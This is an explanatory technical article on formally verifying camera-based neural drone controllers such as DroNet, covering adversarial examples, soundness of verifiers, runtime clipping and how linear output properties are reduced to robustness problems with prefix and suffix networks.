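# Reducing safety properties of perception-based neural controllers to robustness verification

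## Neural networks that steer from camera images, and what it means to verify one

A perception-based controller is a neural network that takes sensor images as input and outputs control commands, or quantities that directly determine those commands. Small drones use such networks to fly. Researchers working on self-driving cars usually call this approach end-to-end driving, which *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) defines as mapping raw sensor readings directly to control signals or trajectories.

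A neural network that steers from camera images learns its steering rule from many thousands of example images, rather than having it written by hand. The rule is spread over hundreds of thousands of numerical parameters that no engineer can interpret by reading them, so anyone who wants assurance about it has to examine the trained network. Formal verification is the strictest way to do this. It means trying to prove mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers, including inputs nobody has tried.

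Some controllers also output an estimate of how dangerous the scene is. A safety requirement can then link the two outputs, for example by requiring the steering to stay gentle when the estimated danger is low. Many tools for checking networks cannot accept a requirement like this. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) shows how to rewrite it as a set of robustness problems, which most of the tools accept.

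### From pixels to numbers

A digital grayscale image is a grid of brightness values, which programmers usually scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. An image 200 pixels wide and 200 high is therefore a list of 40,000 numbers. A neural network N is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns another list, N(x), which may have only one or two numbers.

It does this in layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i takes the numbers zᵢ₋₁ that the previous layer produced and computes

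zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a list of constants called biases, and σ is a simple fixed function. Without σ, the network could only represent a straight-line relation between pixels and outputs, however many layers it had. The most common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Networks for images rely mostly on convolutional layers, which apply the same small block of weights at every position in the picture. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs on the example images are close to the desired ones.

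When an output has to be a probability, the last step is often the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which maps any number a to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05. For example, a drone network in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) ends in sigmoids that give a collision probability for each of several candidate paths.

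### DroNet

In *DroNet*, Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) describe a network that flies a small quadrotor through city streets using one forward-looking camera. The network takes a 200 by 200 grayscale image and outputs a steering value s between −1 and 1 and a collision probability p between 0 and 1. The two outputs share a stack of convolutional layers and separate only at the last layer. The whole network has about 320,000 weights and biases, deliberately few for an image network, because the drone has to react quickly. An ordinary laptop processor, receiving the images over Wi-Fi, processed 20 per second.

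Loquercio and colleagues trained their drone's network on images taken from cars and a bicycle. For steering, they used a public collection of more than 70,000 images from car drives, released by the online school Udacity, and kept only the forward camera's images and the steering angle for each. They trained the steering output to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual angles. For collisions, no suitable data existed, so they fixed a camera to the handlebars of a bicycle and rode it towards cars, pedestrians, vegetation and building sites. This gave about 32,000 images in 137 sequences, which they labelled by hand as 0 if the frame was far from the obstacle and 1 if it was very close. They trained the collision output to minimise binary cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability of collision, this loss is −log p for an image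 labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for an image labelled 0, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty.

Adding the two penalties together from the start worked badly, because the steering error swamped the other. The total was therefore

L = L_steering + max(0, 1 − e^(−(epoch − 10)/10)) · L_collision

where an epoch is one pass through the training data. For the first ten epochs the collision term has weight zero. By epoch 20 its weight is about 0.63, and it goes on climbing towards 1.

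The steering images came from cars and the collision images from a bicycle, so no training image carried both labels, and the training didn't reward or penalise any particular combination of steering and collision probability p. If the network steers gently whenever p is low, that behaviour is a by-product of the training.

Loquercio and colleagues note that p is also not a probability in the strict sense, and describe it as an index of the network's uncertainty. Based on the labels, p can be read more simply as a measure of how much an image resembles those taken from the bicycle just before it reached an obstacle. Here, p is called perceived risk, meaning the danger the network assigns to an image, as opposed to the actual danger.

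Two formulas turn the outputs into flight commands. With k counting the frames, v the forward speed and θ the yaw angle (the drone's rotation about its vertical axis),

vₖ = (1 − α) vₖ₋₁ + α (1 − pₖ) Vₘₐₓ

θₖ = (1 − β) θₖ₋₁ + β (π/2) sₖ

Vₘₐₓ is a top speed that the operators chose for each place. Each new command blends the previous command with the value computed from the current image, which keeps the flight smooth. Loquercio and colleagues set the constants by trial to α = 0.7 and β = 0.5.

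If p stays constant, the speed settles at (1 − p) Vₘₐₓ, so a steady perceived risk of 0.1 means flying at 90% of top speed, and a perceived risk of 1 means stopping. Because low perceived risk leads to fast flight, sharp turns are worth ruling out when perceived risk is low. The smoothing offers only light protection against a bad frame. From a standstill, a single image with p = 0 raises the commanded speed to 70% of the maximum, and a second raises it to 91%. A steering value of 1 corresponds to a 90-degree turn, and half of that goes into the command at once.

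DroNet is old for this field, but its design is still used. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey, describes a series of networks derived from it that are small enough to run on board drones weighing under 50 grams, whereas the original needed an external computer. In *NanoCockpit* (2026), a similar network outputs three collision probabilities, for the left, centre and right of the view, and the drone brakes when the predicted probability passes a threshold.

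### Properties

A requirement becomes something a tool can check once somebody writes it as a property:

for all x: if P(x) then Q(N(x))

P is the precondition, which defines the inputs the property covers, and Q is the postcondition, which the network's output must satisfy for those inputs. An input that doesn't satisfy P cannot violate the property. An input that satisfies P but whose output doesn't satisfy Q is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the property false.

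Shriver and colleagues distinguish several kinds of property, including robustness and reachability. A robustness property applies to a classifier, a network that outputs a score for each class in a list and chooses the class with the highest score. It requires that all inputs in a given region receive the same class. A reachability property requires that all inputs in a given region produce outputs within a given set. Either kind is local if the region is a small neighbourhood, typically everything within some distance of one chosen image, and global if the region is every input the network accepts.

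A toy case makes this concrete. Take a camera with two pixels, of brightness x₁ and x₂, and a network with one hidden layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output layer scores "turn" as h₁ + h₂ and "straight" as a constant 0.5. At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, so the turn score is the difference in brightness between the two pixels. The image (0.9, 0.2) has a turn score of 0.7, so the network classifies it as "turn".

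| Kind of property | Requirement | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Every image with both pixels within 0.05 of (0.9, 0.2) gets the class "turn" | Yes, the turn score never falls below 0.6 |
| Global robustness | Every image gets the class "turn" | No, (0.5, 0.5) gets "straight" |
| Local reachability | Every image with both pixels within 0.05 of (0.9, 0.2) has a turn score between 0.6 and 0.8 | Yes |
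| Global reachability | Every image has a turn score of at most 0.9 | No, (1, 0) has a turn score of 1 |

Global robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer to every input. This seems absurd for an ordinary classifier, but it makes sense for one whose only job is to flag violations, which is the kind property reduction builds. The steering rule for DroNet, however, starts out as a global reachability property because it limits output values and covers all images.

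The last row of the table also shows how testing can miss a fault. The images that break the requirement fill 1% of the square of possible images. Even with only two pixels per image, someone who tried 100 images at random would have a 37% chance of missing them all and wrongly concluding that the requirement holds.

### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

DroNet's collision output was right on 95.4% of test images not used in training. That is good, though a little less impressive beside the 75.6% that Loquercio and colleagues report for a baseline that always outputs "no collision". Any accuracy figure is an average over pictures that somebody happened to take, but a property covers every possible image that meets its precondition. A camera with 256 brightness levels can produce 256 to the power of 40,000 different images of DroNet's size, a number more than 96,000 digits long.

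The gap matters more because networks often don't behave smoothly between the tested images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the network's output changes. It is a counterexample to a local robustness property. In the toy network, moving each pixel of (0.9, 0.2) by 0.15 to get (0.75, 0.35) changes the output from "turn" to "straight".

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) did this to networks trained on Udacity road images to classify each picture as left, straight or right. Their first network was 90% accurate. They tried to push each of 300 images into both of the wrong classes, and succeeded every time with changes of at most 0.82 in L2 distance (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes). Spread evenly over the 49,152 numbers in one of their colour images, that is less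 than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Their second network was slightly less accurate, at 86%, but far harder to fool. Fooling it took a distance of about 121, which, spread the same way, would change every number in the image by more than half the full brightness range.

DroNet has the same weakness. Tian and colleagues attacked the public version of the network in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022). According to Marcello's course slides of the same title (2025), hardly perceptible changes could move the collision probability from 0 to 1. A slower attack that aimed to shift the pair of outputs by at least 0.5 succeeded on 98% of images, but its changes averaged 16% of the image's L2 norm, so they cannot all have been faint. A jump from 0 to 1 is a false alarm that only stops the drone, whereas a drop from 1 to 0 would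 send it forward at close to full speed.

Newer systems have the same problem. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent driving planners on a standard benchmark, changing the front camera's pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. The attacked planners caused collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios. The attacker had full access to the network's weights. Sahu and colleagues assumed no such access and simulated blur, electrical interference and ghost objects in the camera image, which lowered the driving score by up to 99%.

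### Verifiers and falsifiers

An attack of this kind is a falsifier, a tool that searches for an input that violates a property. If it finds one, the property is false. If it finds none, either the property holds or the search missed a violation, and the falsifier can't determine which. A verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. Liu and colleagues list its possible results as "holds", "violated" and "unknown". The proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Shriver and colleagues count more than 475,000 neurons (the individual numbers that its layers compute) in DroNet, and the verifiers available to them either failed to run on it or could not finish in reasonable time.

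A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Liu and colleagues define completeness slightly more strictly, requiring also that the tool never return "unknown" or report a violation that isn't there. Under either definition, a verifier can be sound without being complete, or complete without being sound. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues point out that a falsifier modified to answer "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because a true property has no counterexample to find. Such a falsifier isn't sound, which for a safety claim is a worse defect than being incomplete.

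The distinction matters in practice at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and declares the property proved if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce its counterexample, because the organisers could check that by running the network on it, but could not check a "holds" answer given without a proof in the same way.

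Even a sound verifier usually proves its result about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while real hardware rounds. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, and the order of the additions can also change a result. Szász and colleagues exploited this to build networks that pass verification but behave quite differently once deployed, and the attack succeeded against every verifier they tested. In a controller that hasn't been deliberately sabotaged like this, rounding is more likely to matter when an output is almost exactly at the limit that the property sets.

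## Safety requirements that depend on the risk the network reports

The main worked example of Shriver and colleagues is a rule for DroNet. For every image, if the network reports a collision probability of at most 0.1, the steering angle must lie within 5 degrees of straight ahead. In symbols,

for all x in [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰: if N(x)_P ≤ 0.1 then −5° ≤ N(x)_S ≤ 5°

where N(x)_P is the collision probability p and N(x)_S is the steering angle. On DroNet's scale, where s = 1 means a 90-degree turn, 5 degrees is a steering value of about 0.056.

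Because p is an output, the condition on p belongs in the postcondition, which is "p is above 0.1, or the steering is within 5 degrees". The precondition is only that x is an image with brightness values between 0 and 1. An image therefore breaks the rule only if it produces both a p of 0.1 or less and steering of more than 5 degrees.

### The ten DroNet properties

Shriver and colleagues tested DroNet against ten rules of this kind, which are listed in the appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*. Each band in the table includes its upper end but not its lower end. The last two columns, calculated from DroNet's flight formulas, give speeds as fractions of the top speed Vₘₐₓ when p stays at the bottom of its band, where the drone flies fastest. Sideways speed is the drone's speed perpendicular to its old heading when it turns by the full permitted angle.

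| Reported collision probability p | Steering limit | Forward speed | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | ±5° | 100% | 9% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | ±10° | 90% | 16% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | ±20° | 80% | 27% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | ±30° | 70% | 35% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | ±40° | 60% | 39% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | ±50° | 50% | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | ±60° | 40% | 35% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | ±70° | 30% | 28% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | ±80° | 20% | 20% |
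| 0.9 to 1.0 | ±90° | 10% | 10% |

It makes sense for the permitted angle to grow with perceived risk. A high p usually means something is in the way, and getting around it may take a large turn. The drone has also slowed down by then, so a large turn carries it less far off course. But the limits are round numbers, and the sideways speed they allow isn't constant. It peaks at almost 40% of top speed in the middle of the table. To keep it below 10% throughout, the limit at p = 0.4 would have to be about 10 degrees instead of 40. Because the limits change in steps, an 8-degree turn also, oddly, breaks the rules at p = 0.100 but not at p = 0.101.

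Shriver and colleagues found images that break each of the ten rules, even the tenth, which allows the full ±90 degrees of steering that the flight formulas assume. DroNet's steering output can evidently leave the range from −1 to 1 when the image is strange enough.

### Why use the network's own output as the condition

Some controllers take inputs that an engineer can reason about directly. The neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, take five numbers, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft. One of the system's safety rules applies when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) specify this condition in full as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and three similar bounds.

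No manageable list of bounds on 40,000 pixels can pick out the camera images that contain a wall, because a wall can be bright or dark, near or far, and can fill any part of the picture. The DroNet rules avoid this problem by using the network's own estimate of danger as the condition.

The ten rules above also need no example images. The DroNet properties in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) were each tied to one test image. A typical one required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the original if no pixel changed by more than 2. Twenty such properties cover only images close to the twenty test images, whereas each of the ten rules covers every image the network accepts.

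Rules that relate outputs to each other can catch real faults. *ROAD-R* (2022) added 243 logical requirements to a collection of 22 driving videos to rule out nonsensical combinations of labels. Six leading models, trained on the data alone, broke the requirements more than 90% of the time. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) used the same videos to check whether small changes to an image could make a pair of networks, one that detects objects and one that chooses the driving action, break safety rules they had obeyed on the original. DroNet is a natural candidate for such checks because it was trained on separate images for steering and collisions.

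### Perceived risk and actual risk

Using the network's own output as the condition has a drawback, because a rule of the form "if A then B" holds automatically when A never happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of a system that must eventually answer every request. If no request ever comes, the system meets the requirement regardless of how it would have handled one.

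A network that reported p = 0.11 for every image would satisfy the central rule in the same way. Its steering could be anything, and the drone would fly at 89% of top speed. The full set of ten rules mostly prevents this, because nearly every value of p falls into some band. Apart from one case, a network could then avoid any real limit only by always reporting more than 0.9, which would slow the drone to less than 10% of top speed. The exception is p = 0, where the drone flies at full speed and none of the ten rules applies, because the first band in the appendix starts just above 0. A sigmoid never reaches 0 in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it rounds to 0 once its input is negative enough. The version with p ≤ 0.1 is safer because it includes p = 0.

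Vacuity is a familiar problem in hardware and software verification. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that Beer and colleagues described it in 2001, along with an efficient test for it, and that commercial verification tools now run such tests routinely. For the central rule, the basic test only requires finding one image for which p is at most 0.1. Any counterexample to the rule is such an image, so the test is needed only when the answer is "holds". Because a single unusual image is enough to pass, it is more informative to run the network on ordinary flight images and count how many fall into each band.

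No vacuity test will detect a network that reports low risk at the wrong moment. The table shows the possible outcomes when an obstacle is present or absent and the network does or does not report one. The steering satisfies the central rule in every row, including the one where the network misses an obstacle.

| Obstacle ahead? | Reported p | Steering the central rule allows | What the drone does |
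|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | Any | Slows to 10% of top speed and can swerve |
| Yes | 0.05 | Within 5° | Flies almost straight at the obstacle, at 95% of top speed |
| No | 0.9 | Any | Slows to 10% for no reason, and may turn sharply |
| No | 0.05 | Within 5° | Flies on almost straight, at 95% of top speed |

In the second row the drone crashes without breaking the rule. If the steering output instead responded to the wall with a 30-degree turn while p stayed at 0.05, the turn might save the drone but would break the rule. A counterexample therefore shows that the two outputs disagree, and somebody has to look at the image to decide which one is wrong.

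*Obstacle Avoidance Using a Monocular Camera* (2020) reports how often each case occurred when a drone's collision predictor was tested on batches in which a quarter of the frames were labelled as collisions. Correct alarms made up 23.9% of all frames, correct all-clears 74.3%, false alarms 0.6% and misses 1.2%. The predictor therefore missed 4.8% of the collision frames. The paper describes both kinds of error as on the order of 1%, which is their share of all frames.

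Collision frames also made up a far larger share of the batches than of the flights. The full test set had 189 collision frames and 29,000 others. At the same error rates, the predictor would miss about 9 of the 189 and raise about 180 correct alarms and 230 false ones. So more than half of the alarms would be false, while an all-clear would almost always be right. The few wrong all-clears are the second row of the table. One missed frame need not cause a crash if the predictor raises the alarm on the next, but neighbouring frames look alike, so it probably misses several in a row.

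The gap between perceived and actual risk can be much wider for networks of DroNet's type. In *Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs*, Lamberti, Bellone and colleagues (2024) tested a descendant called PULP-Dronet v2, trained on DroNet's images plus about 1,300 from a very small drone. Flying at up to half a metre per second, it consistently failed to get through a narrow corridor with four fixed obstacles and a 180-degree turn. They then trained two new networks on 66,000 images, each with both a steering label and a collision label. At the same speed, one network got through 80% of the time and the other 100%. Lamberti and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the old training data, in which no image had both labels.

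Loquercio and colleagues had better results with the original network. In their tests, mostly on city streets, the drone avoided fixed obstacles and never flew into anything, but it failed in a forest with no visible path. How well p tracks the actual danger seems to depend heavily on where the drone is flying.

Risk also depends on the drone's speed, which DroNet can't take into account because it computes p from a single image. Loquercio and colleagues suspect that the network relies on the distance to visible objects. If so, a wall two metres ahead would get the same p whether the drone was approaching at one metre per second or at ten.

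A rule about perceived risk is therefore only as useful as the evidence that p is right. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests on labelled images or a second network trained to recognise obstacles, which also makes mistakes.

### Correcting the output instead of verifying it

The central rule involves only p and the steering angle, and the flight software has both before it moves the drone. One line of code can enforce the rule by clipping the angle, which means replacing any angle beyond 5 degrees with 5 degrees in the same direction whenever p is at most 0.1. The clipped controller satisfies the rule for every possible image, without any proof about the network. Enforcing all ten rules takes only a short lookup table. Since enforcement is this easy, it is fair to ask why the network should be verified at all.

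Researchers have gone well beyond clipping by adding a final layer that corrects any output that breaks a rule. Leino and colleagues built one for classifiers, with rules about the order of the class scores, for instance that "clear of conflict" must not come first. The layer reorders the scores if they break a rule, and keeps the network's top choice whenever the rules permit it. It added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds in their tests, and the added time doesn't depend on the size of the network. The layer cannot handle the DroNet rules because they compare outputs with fixed numbers such as 0.1.

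*HardNet* (2024) does handle numerical limits. It moves an output that breaks a linear inequality to a nearby point that satisfies it. The general form of the method requires the set of permitted outputs to be convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two permitted outputs is also permitted. The set permitted by the central rule is not convex. The rule permits p = 0.05 with no steering and p = 0.15 with a 40-degree turn, but it forbids the point halfway between them, p = 0.10 with a 20-degree turn.

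Two newer layers are suitable here because they accept rules containing "or". Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) designed the layer in *Beyond the convexity assumption* for networks that generate artificial data tables. The user puts the outputs in order, and the layer settles them one at a time, changing each as little as it can. If p comes first, the layer keeps p and reduces the steering, whereas if steering comes first, it keeps the steering and raises p. The layer in *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) instead minimizes the total change across all the outputs.

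The permitted output closest to the network's own can be a bad choice for a drone. Suppose the network outputs p = 0.08 and s = 0.5, a 45-degree turn. Clipping satisfies the central rule by reducing s by 0.44, but raising p to just above 0.1 also satisfies it and changes the output by only about 0.02. The closest correction therefore leaves the sharp turn unchanged and barely slows the drone. With all ten rules in force, the closest permitted output has p just above 0.4 and a 40-degree turn, so the drone at least flies more slowly.

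Clipping the steering to fit p assumes that p is right. If p is too low near a wall but the steering is correct, clipping removes the turn that would have avoided the crash. Raising p until the requested turn is permitted would be more cautious. For a 45-degree turn, p would rise to just above 0.5 and the speed would drop to about half its maximum.

Running time can also be a problem, although plain clipping takes practically no time. Pal and Li's layer took about 29 milliseconds per prediction on a simulated cooling system with up to seven rules. If it took as long on the laptop that ran DroNet, the processing rate would drop from 20 images per second to about 13.

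Clipping can also interfere with ordinary flying, because a low p and a firm turn can both be right on an empty road that bends. Loquercio and colleagues report that a baseline that always predicts zero steering had a root-mean-square error of 0.2129 on their test drive. The human driver's steering values therefore had a typical size of 0.2129, or about 19 degrees on the drone's scale, although a few sharp bends may account for much of that. A network that copied the driver perfectly and correctly reported low risk on those bends would break the central rule, and clipping would make its turns too shallow.

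Clipping the network's output does not guarantee a gentle steering command, because DroNet's formula averages each new steering angle with the previous command. If the last command was 80 degrees and the new output is clipped to 5, the next command is 42.5 degrees. The clip has to come after the averaging to limit the command the drone follows.

Clipping hides the fault in the drone's behavior, but the network still produces a low p with a sharp turn. Studies of reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, describe a related problem with safety filters, which replace unsafe actions before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that the trained controller may still choose unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on permanently. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), controllers trained with and without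 a filter did about equally well when the filter was on, but the one trained without a filter did best when it was off. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts this dependence as harmless if the filter is always on in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not limit how well a controller can eventually perform. The dependence becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network on another drone without the filter.

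Checking the unclipped network reveals the fault. Each counterexample is an image an engineer can inspect, and a proof that none exists would make the clip unnecessary. Logging every time the clip changes the network's output gives some of the same information with less work, but only for images the drone has already captured.

Clipping also cannot enforce some properties. To enforce a rule at run time, the software must tell from the current image and output whether the network has broken it. Local robustness can't be checked this way, because the software cannot tell from a single output what the network would output for slightly different images. A filter that reacts to actual danger also needs more information. The steering filter in *ShieldNN* (2020) has a safety proof, but it needs the distance and angle to the obstacle, which a lidar (a laser range sensor) could measure. Clipping is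 the better tool if the only aim is for the central rule to hold, but verification is worth doing to learn whether the network's two outputs are consistent with each other.

### Which requirements linear inequalities can express

The method of Shriver and colleagues accepts a property if its conditions on inputs and outputs can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A linear inequality compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. Several joined by "and" describe a region with flat sides, called a convex polytope, and "or" allows a union of such regions. *Property Reduction*, the documentation page of a related verification tool called DNNV, gives the same conditions. The central rule meets them because its violations form two such regions, one with p ≤ 0.1 and steering above 5 degrees, and the other with p ≤ 0.1 and steering below −5 degrees.

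Shriver and colleagues checked how much this covers using 17 sets of test problems from earlier work on verification. Their method could express everything in 16 of them, and 7 of the 8 types of property they found. Their software, which required separate lower and upper bounds for each input, fully handled only 13 sets. It could not handle properties about changes in brightness or contrast, for example, because those link the pixels to one another.

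Most of the problems behind these figures were alike, which makes the figures less impressive. Shriver and colleagues count about 6,600 properties in the 17 sets, of which about 92% are local robustness properties and only four are global. Researchers had mostly written properties that their tools could already check, so the survey is weak evidence about what a drone's designers might want to require.

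Some of those requirements are not linear. A direct cap on the drone's sideways speed would multiply (1 − p) by the sine of the steering angle, and a weighted sum cannot express that product. Narrow bands of p, each with its own steering limit, can approximate such a curve, and the ten rules have this staircase form. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the standard language for stating these problems, allows nonlinear operations. They also report that most of the tools in the 2026 competition could read most of the problems written in it, though a tool that can read a nonlinear requirement may not be able to prove it.

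Requirements that mix "for every" with "there is" are harder still, such as "for every image with a high collision probability, there is a steering angle that avoids the obstacle". *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) excludes such requirements because verification tools can only search for a single set of values that meets all the conditions at once.

The only set of problems that Shriver and colleagues could not express at all involved behavior over time. It contained two properties of an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car a safe distance from the car in front. A drone's designers would want similar requirements, such as "once p rises above 0.5, the drone stops within ten frames". The ten DroNet rules can't express this because each applies to a single image.

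Shriver and colleagues suggest unrolling, which means chaining one copy of the network for each time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) shows that for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, some limits that change steadily over time can also be written as linear constraints. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes unrolling easier to write down, because one problem can now refer to several networks, or to the same network several times (Roy, Antony and colleagues, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026). Its grammar has no operator for "eventually" or "always", so whoever writes the requirement has to fix the number of steps in advance. A ten-frame requirement for DroNet would involve ten images, or 400,000 pixel values. It would also need a model of how each steering command changes the next image, because otherwise the ten images could be unrelated.

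## How a requirement becomes a robustness problem

The reduction of Shriver and colleagues turns a network and a property into one or more new networks, each required to assign class 0 to every input. Each new network consists of a one-layer prefix network, the unchanged original network, and a suffix network of two small layers. The added layers need no training because their weights follow directly from the property.

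Software engineers have long used reductions of this kind. For example, they reduce rules about a program's whole history to the simpler question of whether the program can reach an error state. Shriver's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks*, applies the same approach to properties, networks and models of the networks' environment.

### Describing the violations

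The first step is to negate the property, which gives a description of its counterexamples. VNN-COMP also follows this convention. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that each problem file describes a counterexample, and that a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

An image violates the central DroNet rule if its collision probability p and steering angle satisfy

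p ≤ 0.1 and (angle < −5° or angle > 5°)

The next step rewrites this condition in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative contains only inequalities joined by "and". The alternatives are called disjuncts. If negative angles are turns to the left, the DroNet rule has two:

- too far left: p ≤ 0.1 and angle < −5°
- too far right: p ≤ 0.1 and angle > 5°

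Each disjunct becomes a separate robustness problem. The rule holds only if both problems hold, and a counterexample to either one refutes it.

Requiring all ten DroNet rules at once would give 20 problems, which is manageable. The number grows much faster when a violation has several "or" conditions joined by "and". If a violation requires each of ten outputs to be either too high or too low, it expands into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 disjuncts.

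### The suffix network

Shriver and colleagues write each disjunct as a system of inequalities

Au ≤ b

where u is a list of the network's outputs followed by its inputs. Each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one inequality, and the matching entry of b is its limit. An inequality with ≥ fits this form once both sides are multiplied by −1. The left-hand DroNet problem limits only p and the angle, so the weights on all 40,000 pixels are zero and can be left out:

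1 · p + 0 · angle ≤ 0.1

0 · p + 1 · angle ≤ −5

The suffix has a hidden layer with one neuron per inequality, which computes ReLU(Au − b). If an inequality holds, its left side is at or below the limit, and the neuron outputs 0. If it fails, the neuron outputs the amount by which the left side exceeds the limit. The two neurons for the left-hand problem are

h₁ = ReLU(p − 0.1)

h₂ = ReLU(angle + 5)

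The network has two outputs after the hidden layer. The first, h₁ + h₂, is the score for class 0, "no violation". The second is the score for class 1, "violation", and is always 0 because its weights and bias are all zero. The robustness property requires h₁ + h₂ to be greater than 0 for every image.

The hidden neurons' values are never negative, so their sum is 0 only if every one of them is 0. They are all 0 exactly when all the inequalities in the disjunct hold, which is when the image violates the rule. The table shows this for four pairs of outputs.

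| Reported p | Angle | h₁ = ReLU(p − 0.1) | h₂ = ReLU(angle + 5) | Sum | Too far left at low risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −8° | ReLU(−0.06) = 0 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | −8° | ReLU(0.2) = 0.2 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | 0.2 | No, the reported risk is too high for the rule to apply |
| 0.04 | 2° | ReLU(−0.06) = 0 | ReLU(7) = 7 | 7 | No, the turn is gentle |
| 0.04 | 8° | ReLU(−0.06) = 0 | ReLU(13) = 13 | 13 | No, the turn is to the right |

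The last pair does break the DroNet rule, but only the right-hand problem can detect it. Its steering condition is −angle ≤ −5, so the steering neuron computes ReLU(5 − angle) = ReLU(−3) = 0, and the sum is 0. If one hidden layer contained the inequalities for both sides, the sum would be 0 only for an angle both below −5 and above 5, which is impossible, so the network would never flag a violation.

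Without the pixel weights, each DroNet suffix has just 12 weights and biases. DroNet outputs steering as s, where s = 1 means 90 degrees, so in practice the weight on steering would be 90 instead of 1.

The same construction covers quite different-looking rules. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) give the example of a clothing classifier that must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker" when it classifies a picture as a coat. With ten classes, a violation must satisfy ten inequalities, nine to make "coat" the highest score and one to put "pullover" below "sneaker". A suffix with ten hidden neurons checks all ten inequalities.

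### Probabilities and linear conditions

The reduction needs linear inequalities, but probabilities usually come from a nonlinear function. When a single probability p comes from a sigmoid, a bound on p is equivalent to a bound on the sigmoid's input a, because the sigmoid always increases with a. For example, p ≤ 0.1 holds exactly when a ≤ ln(1/9), or about −2.2. An engineer whose verifier can't handle sigmoids can remove the final sigmoid and put this limit on a instead.

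A network that divides probability among several classes normally uses the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to that class's score. A limit on one of these probabilities depends on all the scores, and in general no single linear inequality expresses it exactly. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) instead limits the gap between the two highest scores. For a requirement that ignores wrong answers given with less than 80% confidence, the limit on the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A proof then rules out every wrong answer with a confidence above 80%. A counterexample, however, may be one that the requirement was meant to ignore, because with ten classes Afzal's bound guarantees only that its confidence is at least 31%.

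### One network instead of many

Afzal also offers a way to avoid splitting the property into disjuncts, objecting that splitting can produce too many of them and that a verifier working on one can't reuse results from another. Afzal handles "and" with much the same sum of ReLUs, but adds further layers for "or". An "and" layer represents "true" as 0 and an "or" layer represents it as a positive number, so combining them requires converting one form into the other by subtracting the signal from a suitable constant. The number of extra neurons grows only in proportion to the length of the condition.

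The conversion introduces a small error, which depends on a positive number η that the user chooses. With η = 0.02, Afzal's construction for the DroNet rule would flag an image with p = 0.109 and an angle of −8° as a violation, although the rule doesn't apply above p = 0.1. The construction never misses a real violation, so a proof about the combined network is also a proof of the original rule. The user can check whether a counterexample is genuine by running the original network on it. The exact reduction seems the better choice for the DroNet rule, which has only two disjuncts.

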